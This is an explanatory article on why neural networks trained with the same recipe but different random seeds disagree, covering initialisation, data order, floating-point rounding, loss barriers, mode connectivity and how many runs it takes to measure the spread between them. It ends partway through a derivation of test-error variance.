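# How random initialisation and stochastic training make neural networks differ, and how to average the differences out

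## Why the same training recipe gives different networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through example data. The procedure involves random choices, and most software draws them from a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. Training a network twice with the same program and data but different seeds produces two networks with different weights. The two networks usually score about the same on test data, but they do not give the same answer to every test input.

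Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small 14-layer image classifier a hundred times, varying every random choice. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. Accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of only 0.26 percentage points across runs, yet two runs gave different labels to 10.7% of the test pictures on average. Two networks with the same accuracy can disagree this often because one may correctly label some or all of the 1,000 pictures that the other gets wrong.

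Starting from a pretrained model does not remove the problem. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, took the language model RoBERTa-large and trained it further with five seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, mean accuracy was 85.05% and pairs of runs agreed on 94.78% of the items. On COPA, a set of two-way choices about causes and effects, they agreed on only about 68%, where coin flips would agree on half. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained medical-image classifiers in batches of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. A statistical test could not separate the accuracies within a batch, apart from two models in one batch. The share of test images whose label depended on the choice of model ran from 1.2% for one network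 on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. (An image counts here as soon as one model of the 50 dissents, so these figures run higher than disagreement between pairs.)

### Training as a function of data and seed

A loss function turns a network's errors on some examples into a single number, lower for better. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per weight. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope, then recomputes the slopes and repeats. Computing them over all the data at every step is expensive, so practitioners estimate them from a small random subset, a minibatch, and use a different minibatch for the next step. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

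θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (gradient of the loss on minibatch t)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

A training run can then be written as a function, θ = T(D, s), that takes the training data D and the seed s and returns the final weights θ. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) uses similar notation for learned predictors. It calls an algorithm seed-stable if changing s barely changes the predictions, by analogy with an older notion of stability based on changes to the training data.

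For some models, s hardly matters. The loss of a linear model has a single valley, so gradient descent reaches the bottom from any start. Neural network losses are non-convex, so they can have many separate low points, and the random choices determine which one a run reaches. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) also attributes the disagreement that can arise between two models trained on the same dataset to a non-convex model class and a stochastic training process.

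### Where the randomness enters

Every training run starts from random weights. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derives a common rule for setting them in networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a unit with n inputs, the rule draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and sets the biases (constants added to the sums) to zero.

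He initialisation chooses the variance of the starting weights so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. A weighted sum of n inputs has variance n · Var(w) · E[x²]. The inputs x are ReLU outputs from the layer below, and ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so E[x²] is half the variance of that layer's sums. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by n · Var(w) / 2, which equals 1 when Var(w) = 2/n. With 512 inputs, the standard deviation of the weights is 0.0625. Errors in scale compound with depth. He and colleagues calculated that a fixed standard deviation of 0.01, then in use, would make the gradient in an early layer of one well-known image network about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule. The rule sets only the scale of the weights, and their individual values still depend on the random seed.

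The order of the data is another source of randomness. Programs usually reshuffle the training set before every epoch, which changes the contents of each minibatch. Many also apply augmentation, which randomly alters the training examples, such as by cropping a picture or flipping it left to right. Some networks use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. The pattern of on and off units is called the dropout mask.

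The last source of differences is rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which no seed controls. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its final digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums across thousands of parallel threads and, in some operations, adds the partial results in whatever order they finish. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) isolated this effect by training a small network 1,000 times with one such operation as the only source of randomness. After ten epochs the losses were similar, but no two networks had the same weights.

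Deterministic versions of these operations exist, but they are usually slower and guarantee identical results only on the same machine and software. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, wanted outsiders to be able to recompute any training step of a language model, bit for bit, on different hardware. Fixing the seed was not enough, because an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce different random sequences from the same seed, and conventional data loaders change the order of the batches when the number of machines changes. The team fixed both problems and the order of every sum, but their training system ran about five times slower than optimised PyTorch, the standard software.

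Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time and found that each had almost the same effect. Pairs of runs disagreed on 10.7% of test pictures when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% for data order, 10.7% for augmentation and 10.5% for GPU arithmetic. Varying everything together also gave 10.7%, so the effects do not add up. Any one source can produce this much disagreement because training amplifies very small differences, as the next section explains.

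### Why units need different starting weights

Starting every weight at the same value would be simpler, but it cripples the network. Take one input x, two hidden ReLU units with input weights w₁ and w₂, and output weights v₁ and v₂:

f(x) = v₁ · ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂x)

If all four weights start at 0.5, each hidden unit outputs 1 for the input x = 2, so f(2) = 1. With a target of 3, the error is −2. The slopes of the squared error for w₁ and w₂ are both 2 · (−2) · 0.5 · 2 = −4, and those for v₁ and v₂ are both 2 · (−2) · 1 = −4. One training step on this example with a learning rate of 0.1 moves all four weights to 0.9, so the two units are still identical. They will receive identical gradients on every later example too, so the pair behaves like one unit however long training lasts. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes drawing the initial weights independently at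 random as perhaps the simplest way to make the units differ. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that random minibatches do not help, because both units process the same batch. Dropout does help, because it can switch off one unit and leave the other on.

Random starting weights are not strictly necessary, though they are usually said to be. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020), in *Beyond Signal Propagation*, built an image network in which all the units of a layer start out identical. With every source of randomness turned off, it reached 24.79% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the only change was to let the GPU add numbers in any order, rounding noise alone made the units differ, and the network reached 95.37%, compared with 95.40% from an ordinary random start.

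Units can also start with different weights that aren't random. Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021), in *ZerO Initialization*, trained large image networks from a fixed pattern of zeros and ones. *Sinusoidal Initialization, Time for a New Start* (2025) proposes using sine waves to give each unit its own weights. These schemes remove one source of randomness, but going by Summers and Dinneen's figures, I don't expect them to reduce disagreement between networks much while data order or GPU arithmetic still varies.

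### Different weights, same function

Two runs can differ a great deal in their weights without differing in a single prediction. In the two-unit network above, let the hidden weights be (1, −1) and the output weights (1, −1). Then

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

A network with two hidden ReLU units, hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1) computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. For x = 3 it gives 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 − 3 = −3. Swapping the two units changes the hidden weights to (−1, 1) and the output weights to (−1, 1). The function becomes −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which is still x, so both networks give the same output for every input. But every weight has changed sign, and the distance between the weight vectors (1, −1, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1, 1) is 4. The network halfway between them has all weights zero and outputs 0 for every input.

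A layer of k units has k! orderings of this sort, so the raw distance between two trained networks is a poor guide to how differently they behave. Training respects the symmetry. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that if someone swaps units in the starting network and then runs SGD on the same minibatches, the result is the original trained network with those units swapped. (The proof assumes exact arithmetic. On real hardware the swap can reorder some sums and so change the rounding.)

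*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) holds that independent runs often learn essentially the same features in a layer, and that the starting weights determine which unit ends up with which feature. But this reordering of units can't explain all of the difference between runs, because networks that differed only in this way would agree on every test input, and real runs disagree on 10.7% of them. Differences in weights and differences in predictions therefore need to be measured separately.

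### Kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a network gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery. Several different things can make that number uncertain.

Training variability is the part due to the random choices of training, with the data fixed: another seed might have given 66%. Data variability is the part due to having drawn this training set and not another of the same size from the same source. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, who call the former procedural variability, separate the two by imagining the average prediction over infinitely many seeds. A single network's distance from that average is training variability. The average's own distance from what unlimited data would give is data variability. For any one input the variances add:

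total variance = variance of the seed-average over datasets + mean variance over seeds within a dataset

If the data contribute a standard deviation of 0.04 and training contributes 0.03, the total is √(0.0016 + 0.0009) = 0.05. Averaging over more seeds reduces only the training part, so the total falls towards 0.04.

Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the outcome. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, so even a perfect model would have to give a probability. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model could remove. Huang and colleagues include both training and data variability in it, along with any error that arises because the chosen kind of network cannot represent the truth. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2021), an earlier draft of their framework, gives a practical reason for separating training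 variability from data variability. If training contributes more variance than the data, improving training should come before collecting more examples.

More data alone may not remove training variability. Huang and colleagues write that it is present even with infinite data, while *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* argues that any sensible algorithm becomes seed-stable once the training set is large enough. This argument holds for a learner whose predictions converge on the right answer whatever the seed, but it doesn't guarantee stability for a network that stops training after a fixed number of steps.

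The posterior comes from a different approach, Bayesian statistics. This starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights chosen before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that setting gives to the observed data, then rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution is the posterior, and a later section explains how to calculate it.

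The distribution of trained networks over seeds differs from the posterior, although both are distributions over weight vectors that depend on the data. Take a model with one weight w that predicts the same number w for everything, and fit it to four measurements that average 2.0, with noise of standard deviation 1. Gradient descent on the squared error settles at w = 2.0 from every start, so the spread over seeds is zero. The posterior, with a flat prior, is a Gaussian centred on 2.0 with standard deviation 1/√4 = 0.5. Retraining therefore reveals none of the uncertainty about w that remains after four measurements. In a neural network the spread over seeds is not zero, but it depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of epochs, none of which appears in Bayes' rule. Whether the two distributions are similar in a given case is an empirical question.

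### Reducing the spread or reporting it

A practitioner who finds that two runs disagree may want either to reduce the disagreement or to know about it. A company that retrains a model every month, with other software built on its output, doesn't want predictions to change for no good reason. Industry calls these changes churn, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* notes that they can needlessly disrupt downstream systems. A hospital may prefer to see the disagreement. If 50 equally good models disagree about a scan, that is a reason to send it to a doctor, as Lockfisch and colleagues recommend, and a method that returned only one stable label would hide the warning.

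Fixing the random seed makes a training run repeatable, at least on one machine, which is useful for finding bugs. But the result still depends on which seed was chosen, so a patient could still have received a different diagnosis from a network trained with another seed.

Training several networks can serve both aims if one keeps the individual predictions as well as their average, but the two aims require different amounts of computation and come with different guarantees. For very wide networks that predict a number, Huang and colleagues cancel the training variability with one additional network. To report an interval that also covers data variability, they need at least four trained networks and some form of data resampling, because runs on a single fixed dataset don't directly show what another dataset would have given.

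## How small random differences grow during training

Random differences in the starting weights can persist in the final network, and training can also enlarge them. A model with two weights shows that they can persist without growing.

### An example to solve by hand

Let the model predict f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and give it one training example, the input (1, 1) with target 1. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. Its slope is w₁ + w₂ − 1 for both weights, so every step of gradient descent moves them by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ never changes. From starting weights a and b, training ends at

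w₁ = (1 + a − b)/2 and w₂ = (1 − a + b)/2

A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both predict exactly 1 for the training input. For the new input (1, 0), the prediction is w₁, so the first run predicts 0.7 and the second 0.2. If the starting weights a and b are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance t², then a − b has variance 2t², so the prediction at (1, 0) has mean 0.5 and variance 2t²/4 = t²/2 over seeds.

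The data determine the sum of the two weights, but their difference depends on the initialisation. The model is linear and its loss has a single valley, but the valley floor is a line rather than a point because there are more weights than examples. Training for longer or adding copies of the same example would not reduce the spread. Adding a second example at (1, 0) would remove it, as would starting both weights at zero, although zero initialisation does not work in ordinary networks with hidden units.

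### Very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but a very wide one trains almost as if it were. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved this for networks whose layers grow towards infinite width. Each weight in such a network moves very little, because many tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. Over such short distances a straight-line approximation is accurate:

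f(x, θ) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, f₀(x) is the output before training, and g(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. The neural tangent kernel is the product Θ(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′). It measures how much a training step on the input x′ moves the prediction at x. With squared loss, the fully trained network predicts

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q · (Y − f₀(X)), where Q = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹

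X stands for all the training inputs and Y for their targets. Training corrects the errors at X, and Q determines how much of each correction carries over to the prediction at x. The part of f₀(x) that these corrections do not cancel stays in the final prediction, just as the difference w₁ − w₂ did.

At infinite width the kernel is the same for every seed, and the only thing that varies is f₀, which is Gaussian with some covariance K. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the resulting variance over seeds as

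K(x, x) + Q K(X, X) Qᵀ − 2 Q K(X, x)

The two-weight model gives a quick check of the formula. Its gradient g(x) is x itself, so Θ is the ordinary dot product, K is t² times the dot product, and Q = 1/2 for the input (1, 0). The variance is t² + ¼ · 2t² − 2 · ½ · t² = t²/2, as before. In this limit, the spread is zero at the training inputs. Elsewhere it depends on where the training inputs lie but not on their labels, because the targets Y do not appear in the formula.

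Lee and colleagues compared the theory with 100 trained networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on a training set of 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training. The distribution was similar to the Bayesian posterior for the same infinitely wide network, but noticeably different. In theory, the two match if training adjusts only the last layer.

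The formula omits several effects that matter in ordinary networks. At finite width the kernel itself varies with the seed, and Kobayashi and colleagues show that this adds variance proportional to 1/width. The proof also assumes a small learning rate and gradients computed on the whole training set, so the formula doesn't account for data order. Finally, a fixed kernel means that the network's internal features barely change during training, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may be far from this regime.

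The linear theory's biggest omission for this topic is the growth of small differences. In that theory, a tiny difference between two starting points stays tiny or shrinks, so it cannot explain how rounding noise produces as much disagreement as a fresh set of starting weights.

### From one changed bit to a different network

Suppose two runs are a small distance δ apart along some direction in which the loss has curvature h. Their gradients then differ by about hδ, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to

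δ(new) = (1 − ηh) · δ

In a valley h is positive, and the distance shrinks as long as the learning rate η is not too large. On a flat floor h is zero and the distance stays the same. On a ridge h is negative and the distance grows. With h = −1 and η = 0.1, it grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and about 190 million over 200 steps, enough to turn a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ into about 0.1. The loss of a neural network can have many ridges, unlike that of a linear model, which has none.

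*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) derives a general version of this rule, but in its experiments on real networks the distance did not grow exponentially over training. The rule explains how a tiny difference can become large, but it does not reliably predict how fast.

Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would produce the full spread in accuracy between runs. Their main experiment used 100 runs for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for GPU arithmetic. It was 0.26 when everything varied, and between 0.21 and 0.22 for two other combinations. They then fixed every source and changed a single weight in the first layer by one bit, the smallest step the computer's number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308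 to −0.0066514313.

In one pair of runs, the accuracies were 0.18 percentage points apart after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third (41.27% against 30.85%). By the end, both networks were at about 90% again, but their predictions still differed. Over 100 runs, each with one bit changed in a different randomly chosen weight, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 percentage points, and pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test pictures. When all sources of randomness varied, pairs disagreed on 10.7%.

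They repeated the comparison on other models. The figures below show the average disagreement between pairs of runs, which for the language model means disagreement about predicted words. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Model | All sources vary | One bit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 24.9% | 23.4% |
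| One hidden layer, convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 12.7% | 6.4% |
| 14 layers, one-eighth width, CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| 14 layers, normal width, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 14 layers, eight times the width, CIFAR-10 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 18 layers, ImageNet | 20.7% | 20.6% |
| Small language model | 17.4% | 17.7% |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.56% | 0.30% |

Even a network with one hidden layer can amplify small differences, but a one-bit change did not produce the full spread in the MNIST network or the shallow convolutional one (which applies the same small filter at every position in the picture). Wider networks disagree less, but they are also more accurate, and Summers and Dinneen could not tell whether the width or the accuracy was responsible. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the optimiser did not reduce the disagreement, nor did limiting the size of the gradients.

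Studies disagree on whether all sources of randomness matter equally. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied starting weights and data order separately and found that starting weights had the larger effect on predictions. Learning rate does not seem to explain the conflict with Summers and Dinneen's results. Data order mattered more at higher learning rates, and Summers and Dinneen trained with a fairly high one, but when they cut it to a quarter, disagreement was still 11.7% for starting weights and 11.6% for data order. The cause of the conflict is unclear, so it would be unwise to assume in a new setting that either source can stand in for the other.

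### Basins and loss barriers

Disagreement compares what two networks predict. Another way to compare them is to look at the networks that lie between them. For two trained weight vectors θ₁ and θ₂, take a weighted average αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, let α run from 0 to 1, and compute the loss L at each point. The loss barrier is

max over α of: L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

Two networks with a barrier near zero are called linearly mode connected (a "mode" is a low point of the loss), and researchers usually say they lie in the same basin.

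A barrier between two solutions and a disagreement between their predictions can each occur without the other. The solutions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8) of the two-weight model have no barrier, because every point between them also satisfies w₁ + w₂ = 1. But their predictions at (1, 0) are 0.7 and 0.2, so they would give opposite answers with a cut-off at 0.5. The two ReLU networks in the previous section, which differed only in the order of their two units, agree on every input but have a barrier between them. For an input of 3 with target 3, the squared error is 0 for both networks and 9 halfway between them.

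In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used barriers to find when in training a network settles into one basin. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and augmentation. They then measured the error along the line between the two trained networks' weights, and called the network stable at step k if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

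With k = 0, the copies shared only their starting weights. Error on the straight line between their trained weights rose to the level of random guessing in every network except a small one for MNIST, where it rose by less than a percentage point. The rise disappeared when the copies split later. A 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 became stable in this sense after 2,000 of 63,000 steps, or 3% of training, and another CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16, after 1.5%. Two larger ImageNet networks needed 16% and 20% of training. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with a full-length training run after every split and got the same results.

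Runs that start from shared weights after this point therefore tend to stay in the same basin, so their weights can be averaged, as a later section describes.

### Copying a network and disturbing the copy

In Frankle's experiment the copies receive different noise at every step after the split, so it cannot show how much of the divergence comes from the noise and how much from the sensitivity of training itself. Kwok and colleagues separated the two with a procedure that has no other randomness in it:

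1. Choose a network's starting weights, either random or from a pretrained model.
2. Train it for t steps.
3. Make two copies, and add a small random change to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same data order, the same augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure the loss barrier and other differences between the results.

Without the change in step 3, the two copies end up identical. The size of the change is a percentage of the overall size of the starting weights. Its direction is either random or that of a single extra training step.

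For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training led to a large barrier at the end. Kwok and colleagues then made a change of this size to fewer and fewer weights, and changing one weight out of roughly a million was still enough. The same small change produced much smaller barriers when they made it 0.5% of the way through training (step 125 of 25,000, about a third of the way through the first epoch). Halfway through training, it took a change of about 10% to produce any barrier.

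The sensitive period is short, but nothing Kwok and colleagues tried removed it. The most stable design was a shallower network with twice the width and a similar number of weights. This fits the theory of wide networks, though they offer that explanation only as speculation. Extending warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value, from 2% to 20% of training also helped. Combining the wider network with the longer warm-up helped more than either alone, but changes at the very start of training still led to barriers. The main text and the appendix give opposite results for batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the study does not settle what these settings do.

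Pretraining made image networks far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. After full pretraining, changes of up to 1% produced barriers that rounded to 0.00. When they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 instead, the largest barrier was 0.01.

Language models did not follow this pattern. For BERT, an older language model with public checkpoints from several stages of pretraining, the final checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five fine-tuning tasks. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a model with a billion weights, less stable when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that it becomes brittle. Starting from a pretrained model therefore does not guarantee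 that fine-tuning runs will end in the same basin.

### Why late noise still changes the predictions

Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for a number of epochs and then let one source of randomness vary. When they did this after 50 of the 500 epochs, the standard deviation of the final accuracy was nearly as high as when the source varied from the beginning. It fell only gradually as they introduced the randomness later. These results seem to contradict the idea that training is sensitive mainly in the first epoch, because noise introduced at epoch 50 should then have much less effect.

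Part of the answer is that a single small change produces smaller barriers than continuing noise. Kwok and colleagues disturbed a network once and then kept everything identical. In the experiment with late noise, the runs could receive different random choices at each of the remaining 44,000 or so steps, and each of these pushes them apart again. When Kwok and colleagues compared the two directly, a single change about as large as the noise in one training step produced smaller barriers than noise that continued from the same point.

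The studies also measured different things. Kwok and colleagues reported mainly barriers, while Summers and Dinneen measured the spread of accuracy and did not look for barriers. Frankle and colleagues measured both barriers and disagreement on the same networks. As they moved the split later, the barrier vanished, but the number of test pictures that the two copies classified differently stayed about the same for most split times. The weights of the two copies also stayed far apart. When the 20-layer network was split at step 2,000, the copies ended up more than half as far apart as the weights move during the whole of training, yet every network on the line between them was about as accurate as they were. So the runs with late noise could well have been in one basin and still have disagreed about as much as separate runs.

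This does not always hold. When Frankle and colleagues removed most of the weights from the 20-layer network and retrained what remained, barriers and disagreement fell together. Unstable copies of the reduced network disagreed on about 1,100 of 10,000 test pictures, and stable copies on about 350. The stable copies also had lower error, 8.5% compared with 11%, but that explains only part of the drop in disagreement.

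### Do separate runs learn different functions?

A barrier between two separately trained networks might mean only that their units are in a different order. Researchers have tested this by reordering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible and measuring the barrier again. According to the history in *BUMP* (2026), the idea began as a conjecture that reordering would put all ordinary solutions in one basin. The first demonstration worked only for networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Later work extended it to other normalisation methods and, using a broader class of symmetries, to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies the approach to public, independently trained billion-parameter transformers.

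Without such alignment, networks on the straight line between the weights of separate runs usually perform worse than the trained networks at its ends. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) describes this as typical for raw weights, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) names shared early training and alignment as the two settings in which performance commonly holds up along the line. Even with alignment, averaging can greatly reduce accuracy in networks of ordinary size. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of five separately trained 20-layer networks in random proportions, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 72 percentage points below that of the individual networks. After they aligned all five jointly, the gap was still about 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 41 on CIFAR-100.

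Kwok and colleagues tried aligning their disturbed copies, but this did not lower the barriers. They conclude that the copies had learned different functions, though a better matching method might find an alignment that theirs missed. Even a perfect alignment would not change which test pictures two networks disagree on.

Fort and colleagues trained small image networks from several random starts and saved checkpoints along the way. They compared the predictions of checkpoints from the same run, and those of the final networks from different runs. Checkpoints from the same run largely agreed, while networks from different starts disagreed much more. The weight vectors from different starts were also nearly at right angles, but this is weaker evidence of a difference, because reordering a network's hidden units can change the angle without changing its predictions.

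Networks from separate training runs also disagreed more on unfamiliar inputs than networks from a single run. Fort and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and showed them photographs of house numbers. They measured how far the predicted probabilities of five networks lay from their average, on a scale where zero means identical predictions. The figure was 0.384 for networks from five separate runs and 0.153 for networks from a single run. It was 0.034 for networks made by adding Gaussian noise to one solution, with the noise scaled to how much each weight had varied late in training.

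They also built a curved path of low loss between two separate solutions. Accuracy stayed roughly constant along the path, but the predictions changed, so networks with equal loss can compute different functions.

Frankle's copies show that networks in one basin can still predict differently. Two late checkpoints of one run share almost all of their training, whereas two copies that split after 3% of training train with different noise for the remaining 97%. Lion and colleagues also found useful differences within a basin. Averaging the predictions of five networks that shared their early training gave 94.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 94.43% from five separate runs. On the harder CIFAR-100, the separate runs had a clearer advantage, with 78.15% against 75.92%. A later section covers such ensembles.

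Differences between runs can shrink as well as grow during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked the predicted probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word) through training. At first, every run gave all tokens nearly equal probability. The runs then became sharply more alike, moved sharply apart, and finally grew slowly more alike again. This last phase was faster in larger models and never occurred in the smaller ones. The runs converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and on function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words.

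## Measuring the spread between runs

Training amplifies small differences unpredictably enough that the surest way to measure how much runs of the same recipe vary is to train several times and compare the results.

### A procedure

1. Decide which random choices to vary. To learn how much the result would change if someone repeated the training, vary all of them. To learn how much one source contributes, vary that one and fix the rest.
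2. Give the starting weights, the data order and the augmentation a seed each, so that each can change alone.
3. Train two networks with every seed the same. Any difference between them comes from the hardware's arithmetic or from a random choice that no seed controls.
4. Train n networks with different seeds. Keep everything else the same, including the test set and the rule for stopping.
5. Save every network's answer to every test input as well as its score.

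The results to report from the saved answers are the mean and standard deviation of the score, the average disagreement over all pairs of runs, and each input's error rate over runs. Suppose seven of ten runs label a picture "cat" and three label it "dog". Of the 45 pairs of runs, 7 × 3 = 21 disagree, or 47%. If the picture shows a cat, its error rate is 30%. Averaging over all the pictures gives the overall disagreement and the mean error, while the error rates for individual pictures show which ones cause the spread.

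Step 1 matters most when training is short. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, gave each of three sources of randomness its own seed and trained 4,000 small CIFAR-10 networks per setting. After one epoch, varying a single source gave 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying only the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 for varying all three. The 64-epoch result agrees with Summers and Dinneen's results for long training, but varying only one source in short training underestimates the spread.

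### How many runs

A standard deviation estimated from a handful of runs is very uncertain. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek with three different seeds, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their benchmark. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7, assuming the scores are normally distributed. The three scores look more like an occasional bad run than like even scatter, but it would take many more runs to tell.

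The table applies the same calculation to a measured standard deviation of 0.15 points.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.10 to 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.13 to 0.17 |

Comparing two recipes takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.15 points for both, and each gets n runs. The standard error of the difference between their mean scores is

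0.15 · √(2/n)

With five runs each, the standard error of the difference is 0.095 points, so a measured difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes n = 2 · (0.15/0.05)² = 18 runs each, where 0.15 is the standard deviation between runs.

Even 18 runs each would miss a true difference of 0.1 points about half the time, because the measured difference has to be nearly 0.1 to be significant at the 5% level. To detect a true difference Δ nine times out of ten when the standard deviation is σ, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula

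n = 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ)²

For σ = 0.15 and Δ = 0.1, this gives 48 runs per recipe. For their Greek model, confirming the largest effect they had seen, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per recipe, and confirming one of 3.2 points would have taken about 40, neither of which was feasible for them.

Using the same seeds for both recipes probably won't help much. Pairing runs reduces the error only if a seed that is lucky for one recipe is also lucky for the other. Changing a single bit was enough to produce a different network, and changing the recipe disturbs training far more.

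More runs also don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test pictures. Suppose the difference between the two recipes' error rates on the same picture has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the average difference has a standard error of 10/√10,000 = 0.1 points, no matter how many times the networks are retrained. A claim about new pictures has to include this uncertainty too.

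### Better networks or luckier ones

A run can score well because it produced a better network, or because the network happens to do well on the particular test images. Jordan separated these two explanations by training a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.56 points after 4 epochs, 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64. The 64-epoch runs averaged 94.42%, but the best and worst were 1.4 points apart, and some seeds exceeded 95%.

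To test whether a seed that does well on some pictures also does well on others, Jordan split the 10,000 test pictures into halves. After 64 epochs, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average of all runs on the other half by only 0.02 points. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. But after 4 epochs, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

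A simple model explains the spread after long training. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that get picture i wrong. Whether one run gets it wrong is then like the toss of a biased coin, which has variance eᵢ(1 − eᵢ). The test error is the sum of n such tosses divided by n. If the tosses are independent, their variances add, and dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of test error = (1/n²) · Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

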